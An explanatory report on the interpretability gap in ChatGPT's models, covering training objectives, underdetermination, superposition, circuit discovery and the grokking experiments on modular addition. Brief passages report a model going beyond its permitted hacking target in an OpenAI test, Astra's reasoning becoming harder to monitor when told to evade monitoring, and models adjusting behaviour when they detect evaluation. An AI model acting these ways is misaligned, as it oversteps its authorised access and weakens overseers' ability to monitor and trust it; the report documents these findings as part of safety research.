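# ChatGPT's Optimised Performance and the Internal Operations Its Developers Do Not Understand

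## What ChatGPT is trained to do and what its developers know about it

ChatGPT is a conversational program that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. OpenAI has replaced the underlying model many times since. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. This model can operate a computer, write software and draft legal documents for users, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

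OpenAI's engineers wrote a training procedure that set billions of numbers, which together determine every answer the model gives. Nobody at OpenAI wrote down the steps by which it answers a question. Developers can inspect every number at any time, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

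### From a prompt to the next token

ChatGPT's models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations, loosely inspired by the brain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives neither an architecture nor a size in its short account of Astra's training, so this report uses GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, to illustrate scale. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model.

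When a user enters the prompt "The capital of France is", a small program first splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens and rare words are split into several, so this prompt becomes five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) and combines it with information about the token's position in the sequence. The resulting lists are the initial contents of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps at each position in the text. Numbers that the model computes while processing a particular text are called activations. Unlike the parameters, they change with every prompt.

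The residual stream then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, which each compute something from the stream and add the result to it. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the stream. At the position of "is", a head might put most of its weight on "France" and copy over information about that country. GPT-3 has 96 heads in every layer.

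The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a grid of parameters to get a longer list (49,152 numbers in GPT-3), bends each number with a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. A neuron is one unit in that longer list, and its activation is a single number. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million of them. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the whole layer as

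$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since every part only adds, the final stream equals the starting lists plus everything that the heads and MLPs wrote along the way. Researchers lean heavily on this property, because it lets them split a result into the contributions of separate components.

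After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts these scores to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "located" and "a", with scores of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A program then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. ChatGPT repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

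### What each stage of training scores

Before training, the parameters are random and so is the output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the first and longest stage, pre-training, in plain terms: the model gets a snippet of text and has to predict the next word, and after each attempt a separate algorithm nudges the parameters so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. The objective, meaning the quantity that training raises or lowers, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

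$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens of the text. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as the probability approaches zero. With invented but plausible probabilities, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" works out like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Cost |
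|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The capital | of | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of | France | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The average loss is 2.24. If a change to the parameters raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.95 and leaves the other terms in the average unchanged, the average falls to 2.22. The objective measures only this drop. The training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates for every parameter whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the average, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

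A model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. To get from one to the other, OpenAI used human ratings. In the recipe it published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a sibling of the first ChatGPT, people compared several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5 that chance is 73 per cent. The language model's parameters then move so as to increase

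$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the average score of its answers $y$ to prompts $x$, minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities $\pi_\theta$ drift away from those it had before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Without it the model tends to slide into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly.

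The newer part of the training is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. In its account of Astra, OpenAI says reinforcement learning gave the model its ability to produce a long chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, but does not name the tasks or the scoring rule. In a common textbook version, the model might make sixteen attempts at a problem and reach the right answer in four. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the four successful attempts and lowers it in the other twelve, in proportion to those differences. A right answer reached through faulty steps gets the same 0.75 as one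 reached through sound steps.

All of these formulas take in probabilities or finished text. None has a term for what a particular head or neuron does, so two sets of parameters that give identical probabilities on the training text get identical scores. One exception is the penalty that many developers add on large parameters, but it depends only on the size of the numbers, not on what they compute. Developers can also grade the chain of thought, but that too is text the model produces. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, compared training to evolution because neither selects for something that people can understand. Such a process can be expected to have side effects. TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* (2026) reported that when one of OpenAI's models kept bringing up goblins, the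 company attributed it to "many small incentives" in training.

Each stage of training optimises a single number, but the model gains broad abilities because pre-training computes that number over very varied text. The text includes worked sums, chess games, court judgments and French sentences next to their English translations. A model that can multiply will put more probability on the correct token after "17 × 24 =" than a model that cannot, and gradient descent strengthens any internal computation that improves the guess, on any subject. The resulting abilities go well beyond imitation. OpenAI reported in its launch post that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. The training formulas contain nothing about primes, and no engineer supplied a method for finding the proof.

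### What developers know, and what "understand" can mean

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that developers set a model's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The mechanisms that do the cognitive work emerge from these ingredients, he wrote, and developers understand them poorly. Ordinary software is different in that a food-delivery app, for example, lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told Quanta Magazine that developing these models resembles growing tomatoes, since a gardener waters and weeds but still cannot explain how the plant works. Lawfare cited Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher, as saying that nobody knows which strategies a model has learned because nobody programmed them.

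ChatGPT's developers understand it completely in the sense that they can write down every step of its arithmetic. Given the parameters and a prompt, a person with enough patience could calculate the probabilities of the next token by hand. For GPT-3, this would take roughly 175 billion multiplications per token.

Knowing a trained model's arithmetic is different from knowing its mechanism, the step-by-step method by which it turns an input into an output, described so that a person can follow why each step is there. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on an advocacy site with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among its authors, explains the difference using a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer in terms of quantum fields would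 be correct but useless. A language model's arithmetic is roughly like the physics in this example, and its mechanism is like the gears. The page also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. It puts current understanding of language models at less than a thousandth of that level, but admits that this figure was not calculated, so it is best read as an expression of pessimism. Quanta Magazine notes that researchers have worked out some procedures, including how models retrieve words from earlier in a sentence and do simple arithmetic. There is no comparable account of most of what ChatGPT does.

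People also say that they understand a thing when they can predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. Developers can compute the model's output for any one prompt by running the model on it, but the arithmetic gives them no general rule for other prompts, so they rely on tests. In one OpenAI test, a model is given a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra did so in none of the cases. This is evidence about Astra's behaviour, and OpenAI could gather it without knowing the mechanism. Six days after the launch, though, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a behavioural test can confirm that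 a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

Safety researchers want to know the mechanism largely because it should help them predict the model's behaviour, but the connection between the two is weaker than it sounds. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation may capture one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that even a well-tested explanation does not guarantee control.

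### What developers and investors have told the public

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the inability to see the logic behind a model's conclusions. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack were among the signers. The firm later repeated the claim to the British Parliament. The supposed solution was meant to show that openly released models were safe enough to need no special rules.

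Researchers in the field rejected the claim. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's 2024 article on the firm's lobbying, reports that Nanda called it "massively against the scientific consensus" and said that almost anyone working in machine learning should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim to a US Senate forum, later conceded that it was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect". *If Anyone Builds It*, which takes the opposing side in the argument, reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

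On 30 May 2024, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how GPT works. Altman answered, "We certainly have not solved interpretability" (*Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, 2024). Thompson then asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that people generally considered the systems safe and robust, and added that a better understanding of what happens inside them could help verify safety claims. That same year, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate to say we don’t understand how neural networks work".

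In an April 2025 essay, Amodei extended the admission to the whole industry, writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Two months later, Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* found that none of the AI companies disputed the point, although they argued that people need not fully understand a technology to trust it. The column also printed an explanation by ChatGPT, which described the process behind its responses as largely opaque. ChatGPT's description of itself is weak evidence, but it has some value here because a person at OpenAI checked the passage and confirmed that it was accurate.

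The most quoted statement around the release of Astra concerns AI's effects on the world, rather than how the model works internally. On 1 September 2026, Altman wrote, "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." Someone who knew every mechanism inside Astra could still agree with him. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) combined his post with a report in *The Information* about a technique that obscures some or all of the model's reasoning, and presented Astra as a machine that people may never fully understand.

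In its technical statements that week, OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that explicitly told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. According to the system card, auditors therefore need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Reading it had never shown developers how the model works internally, but the decline took away some of the evidence they use to anticipate what a model will do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, likewise said that week in the Astra edition of *Behind the Curtain* that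 audits were getting really hard and that new techniques, for instance from interpretability, would have to help.

### Does the ignorance matter?

Several people accept that the mechanism is unknown but think the alarm about it goes too far. Altman argued in Geneva that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet we know that people can follow rules, and we can ask them to explain themselves. On this view, observed behaviour can support predictions, and so justify trust, without knowledge of the mechanism. That is plainly true of colleagues and surgeons, but it is less clear how far it applies to ChatGPT. People judge a stranger against a lifetime's experience of others, while the record for a new model is short. Barez and colleagues add that some models recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so a good test record may be weaker evidence than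 it appears. Asking for an explanation helps only if the explanation matches what happened inside the model.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional argued in October 2026, against Amodei, that the present situation is not unprecedented, because steam engines worked long before the science of thermodynamics existed. The engine builders had no general theory of heat and work, but they could say what the piston, the valve and the condenser were each for, because they had put them there. Nobody can identify the parts of a language model in this way. The comparison does show that useful machines can come before the theory that explains them, and that ordinary scientific work can supply that theory later.

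Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* sharply criticises the stories AI companies tell about their models' choices. It argues that "black box" refers to the difficulty of explaining the mathematics by which a model links words, not to moral decisions. This is a fair warning against attributing motives to a model because its workings are not understood, but the article does not explain those workings.

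Thomas Fel, who studies vision models at Harvard, would drop the phrase "black box." "I think of it more as a glass box," he told the Harvard Gazette in *'A beautiful puzzle'*, since all the weights and numbers are visible but researchers do not yet know what they mean. Fel was speaking of models that interpret images, but his description applies equally well to the arithmetic of language models. Full access to that arithmetic is very useful. Hyperdimensional observes that most natural sciences struggle to get data, whereas here the information is complete from the start. Researchers can also overwrite an activation in the middle of a computation and see how the output changes, then restore the old value and run the same prompt again.

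## Why training on outputs does not settle the internal method

Many internal methods can usually produce good outputs, so developers cannot tell from a good training score which one a model uses. This is one of several theoretical reasons to expect that developers will not understand a well-trained model. These arguments rest on different premises, and none proves that understanding is impossible.

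### Two ways to find the larger number

Consider two tiny networks that take in two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and output the larger one. Both use the ReLU, a common function in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. One network has a single neuron and computes

$$b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

The other has two neurons and computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big).$$

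The one-neuron network starts from $b$ and adds the amount, if any, by which $a$ exceeds it. The two-neuron network adds the sum of $a$ and $b$ to the distance between them and halves the total.

| $a$ | $b$ | One-neuron network | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | (10 + 4 + 0) / 2 = 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 | (10 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 7 |

They agree on every other pair too. When $a$ is larger, both formulas simplify to $a$, and otherwise both simplify to $b$. In fact they belong to an endless family, because

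$$ta + (1-t)b + (1-t)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

gives the larger number for any $t$ between 0 and 1. Setting $t=0$ gives the one-neuron network and $t=\tfrac12$ the two-neuron network. An objective that depends only on outputs gives the whole family the same score, however many examples it includes. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

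Networks with different parameters can use the same method. For example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weight coming out leaves the method unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version of this for the lists of numbers that represent words. Someone could apply an invertible linear transformation to every list and undo it in the weights that read the list, and the model would behave identically. A single number in a list therefore has no fixed meaning of its own.

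Recording or setting a network's internal units can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs. If someone forces $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ to zero while the inputs are 7 and 3, the one-neuron network outputs 3 and the two-neuron network outputs 5. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for two noisy networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one that passes the signal along a chain. Their output probabilities are identical at a fixed delay after the input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. If some units go unrecorded, different mechanisms can again produce identical data. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, setting one of the hidden units once distinguished two such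 mechanisms.

Developers can learn little about a model's method from a high score, because different methods can produce the same outputs. This does not make the method itself hard to understand. Both ways of finding the larger number are easy to follow once someone writes them down. It also does not show that training is equally likely to produce each possible method, although researchers have found trained networks with equal scores and different internals.

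A training penalty on large parameters can narrow down the method, but the network with the smallest parameters is not always the one with the fewest steps. A common form of the penalty adds up the squares of the parameters. Since a neuron's incoming weights can shrink while its outgoing weight grows, the fair comparison is between the versions of each network with the lowest penalty. Counting the direct connections from the inputs, the lowest possible sum of squares is $t^2 + (1-t)^2 + 2\sqrt{2}$, which is 3.83 for the one-neuron network and 3.33 for the two-neuron network, the lowest in the whole family. A penalty on the sum of absolute values reverses the order, with 3.83 for one neuron and 5 for two.

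Limited capacity also narrows the choice of internal methods, since a network with room for only one neuron cannot use a method that needs two. But a shortage of neurons makes the remaining methods harder to interpret.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction in activation space, that represents something identifiable, such as a mention of a particular person. If every neuron held exactly one feature, researchers could interpret a model one neuron at a time. Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used toy networks to show why training might instead produce superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

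They generated artificial inputs $x$ with $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze these $n$ numbers into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Here $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and each column $W_i$ of the grid $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

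$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

A network with only two dimensions for five features of unequal importance represented more of them as sparsity increased. When all five features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

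Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart as seen from the centre. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and between corners further apart it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, and $b$ is zero, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the two absent features with readings of 0.31 keep them, an error called interference.

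A short calculation shows why training leaves it in place. The table sums the squared errors from activating each of five equally important features alone at full strength, again with $b = 0$.

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Error without the ReLU | Error with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one dropped | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

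Without the ReLU, dropping three features gives the lowest loss. With the ReLU, the pentagon gives a slightly lower loss than dropping them. Training can then reduce the remaining interference by making $b$ slightly negative and the directions slightly longer.

Superposition is useful only when features are rarely active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. The reconstruction then has 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two features that are present. At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features are active together in about 8 per cent of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, this would happen in 81 per cent of inputs.

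Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the short list, which turns its entries into neurons like those in a language model's MLP layers. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron held one feature as long as the features were active at least half the time. When they were active at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so it helps to represent four features. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of many of 100 sparse features, although the obvious method needs two neurons for each feature. Overlapping directions can therefore support computation as well as storage.

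A language model has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than the toy model's pentagon. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically overlap by only about 0.009. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the case for superposition in ChatGPT assumes that there are more useful features than neurons and that most features are rarely active. Both assumptions were built into the toy data, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. According to Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the interpretability company Goodfire has argued that many single neurons in language models are already interpretable. Even if superposition is widespread, the features may be recoverable. Mathematicians have shown that a sparse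 list can often be reconstructed from a shorter one, and sparse autoencoders attempt to do this for language models.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation of a network's mechanism usually consists of an algorithm and a claim about which part of the network carries it out. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes their tests.

The one-neuron network shows how this can fail. Suppose researchers test it only on zeros and ones. One concludes that it computes a logical OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and that its neuron detects "$a$ without $b$". Another concludes that it finds the larger number and that the neuron measures how far $a$ exceeds $b$. Both explanations match every output and activation in the tests, but they predict different outputs for inputs of 7 and 3.

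In 2025, Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that several different circuits (connected parts that together carry out one identifiable operation), several interpretations and several ways of matching an algorithm's variables to activations could satisfy the field's criteria at the same time. Because the search was exhaustive, looking harder would not have removed the ambiguity.

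OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 forerunner of ChatGPT's models, also contains largely different subnetworks that can do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the model must continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for a small subnetwork that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty on reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues argue that superposition in high dimensions naturally produces alternatives like these.

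GPT-2 may not contain two independent copies of the method. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller subnetwork and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though about 93 per cent of the larger subnetwork's connections were still in place. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the larger subnetwork works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Showing that a part can do a task in isolation does not establish that the intact model uses that part for the task.

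Yavuz looked for alternatives within small groups of neurons in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question often shifted the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no shared neurons could each reverse it alone. This happened much more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

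Better tests can remove some of the ambiguity. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons of Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This result could mean either that the 12 neurons stored the fact or that they carried a constant signal the model needs for any answer. In a further test, replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly constant from one question to the next.

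Multiple explanations may also be harmless if they predict equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, for a task that consists of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were rare or common. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The different circuits therefore seem to describe one computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits in its experiments were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to check each case. Whether the differences matter also depends on the explanation's purpose, since either of the formulas above can predict the larger of two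 numbers, but someone who plans to edit a neuron needs to know which formula the network uses.

Some useful claims about a model's circuits can be true even when the explanation is not unique. For example, the claim that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer can be true even if several such sets exist. He et al. tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models and certified 220 of them, with a fixed limit on the chance of error.

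### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. With 300 neurons there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons. An algorithm might avoid checking every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether such an algorithm could be fast in every case.

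One circuit-discovery problem is to find, for a given network, input and number $u$, a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. It is hard even for shallow networks, and even getting reliably close to the smallest circuit is intractable. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is harder still, which helps to explain why a circuit that looks right on a set of test sentences may fail elsewhere. The proofs cover multilayer perceptrons by themselves, not whole transformers.

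The result depends heavily on asking for the smallest circuit. The problem becomes easy if researchers accept any working circuit with at least one neuron it needs. They can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit they had just before that last removal works and needs the removed neuron. This takes at most one test per neuron, but the circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing.

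NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier than that. Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that finding the best parameters for a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even when each input is just two numbers, yet companies train enormous networks. This is only partly reassuring, because developers can watch the loss fall and stop when it is low enough for their purposes, but nobody searching for the smallest circuit in a large model knows how small it is. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

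### Concepts without a human word

Even a complete and unique explanation has to be in terms that people understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this may require new words, because people and machines divide up the world differently and some of a model's concepts will have no human equivalent. Their example is move 37 of the second game that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues think that a general pattern people had not thought of may lie behind it. Elhage and colleagues had a similar concern when they tried to define a feature. They were reluctant to require that features be understandable to people, because a program that predicts protein shapes might discover a chemical structure unknown to chemists.

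Familiar words can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the neuron responds to something systematically different from what people mean by sentiment, and that using the ordinary word hides the difference. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that simplified explanations often contain the explainer's own concepts, which readers mistake for the model's.

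Hewitt and colleagues concede that a concept without a word can still be described, but argue that the description might be long and awkward to combine with other ideas, as it would be if English had no word for "house". Their own best evidence suggests that people can learn unfamiliar concepts. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles.

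It is also uncertain how far examples from board games apply to ChatGPT. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, whereas ChatGPT's models start from human writing and so may pick up mostly human concepts. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could weaken this tendency, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not people have words for the concepts behind it. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, but they do not measure how many of a language model's concepts lack a word today.

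## Experiments on small models trained for a single task

If a network is small enough, researchers can often find out which method it learned in training. They choose a task whose correct answers are easy to check, train the network themselves and then work through its parameters. They can also retrain it with a slightly different design to see whether the method changes.

### Addition on a dial with 113 positions

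The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 gives 13. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

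They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had reported similar late jumps in 2022 and called them "grokking".

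When Nanda and colleagues examined the parameters, they found trigonometry. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The first set of parameters converts $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine these values to get the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
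$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The last set of parameters uses both results to score every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

A dial with only 7 positions shows why the right answer gets the highest score. Take $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, which add up to 9, or 2 on this dial. For $c = 2$, the score is $\cos(2\pi k \cdot 7/7) = \cos(2\pi k)$. The angle is a whole number of turns, so for every $k$ the score is 1, the largest value a cosine can have. For any other candidate, the angle is not a whole number of turns, so the score is below 1.

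| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Adding several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 positions, where a single frequency gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained network relied on five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

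Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. The scores can be split into waves of different frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. They ran a similar test on the neurons. According to the account, the neurons pass on only ten useful quantities, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only the ten corresponding directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The loss should not have risen this much if the network also had a second working method elsewhere.

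The explanation is slightly incomplete at the level of single neurons. A formula with one frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well but fits the other 79 less well. Replacing the 433 with the formula raised the loss by 3 per cent without affecting accuracy. Still, very little of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, and nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check when the network had started using them. For about 1,400 passes it only memorised. Between then and pass 9,400, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to performance on the training pairs. The network was replacing its memorised list with the trigonometric method, even though the training loss and the test loss both stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, when the penalty on large parameters removed what was left of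 the memorised answers. The jump did not happen without that penalty or another form of regularisation, and with enough training data test accuracy rose without a delay.

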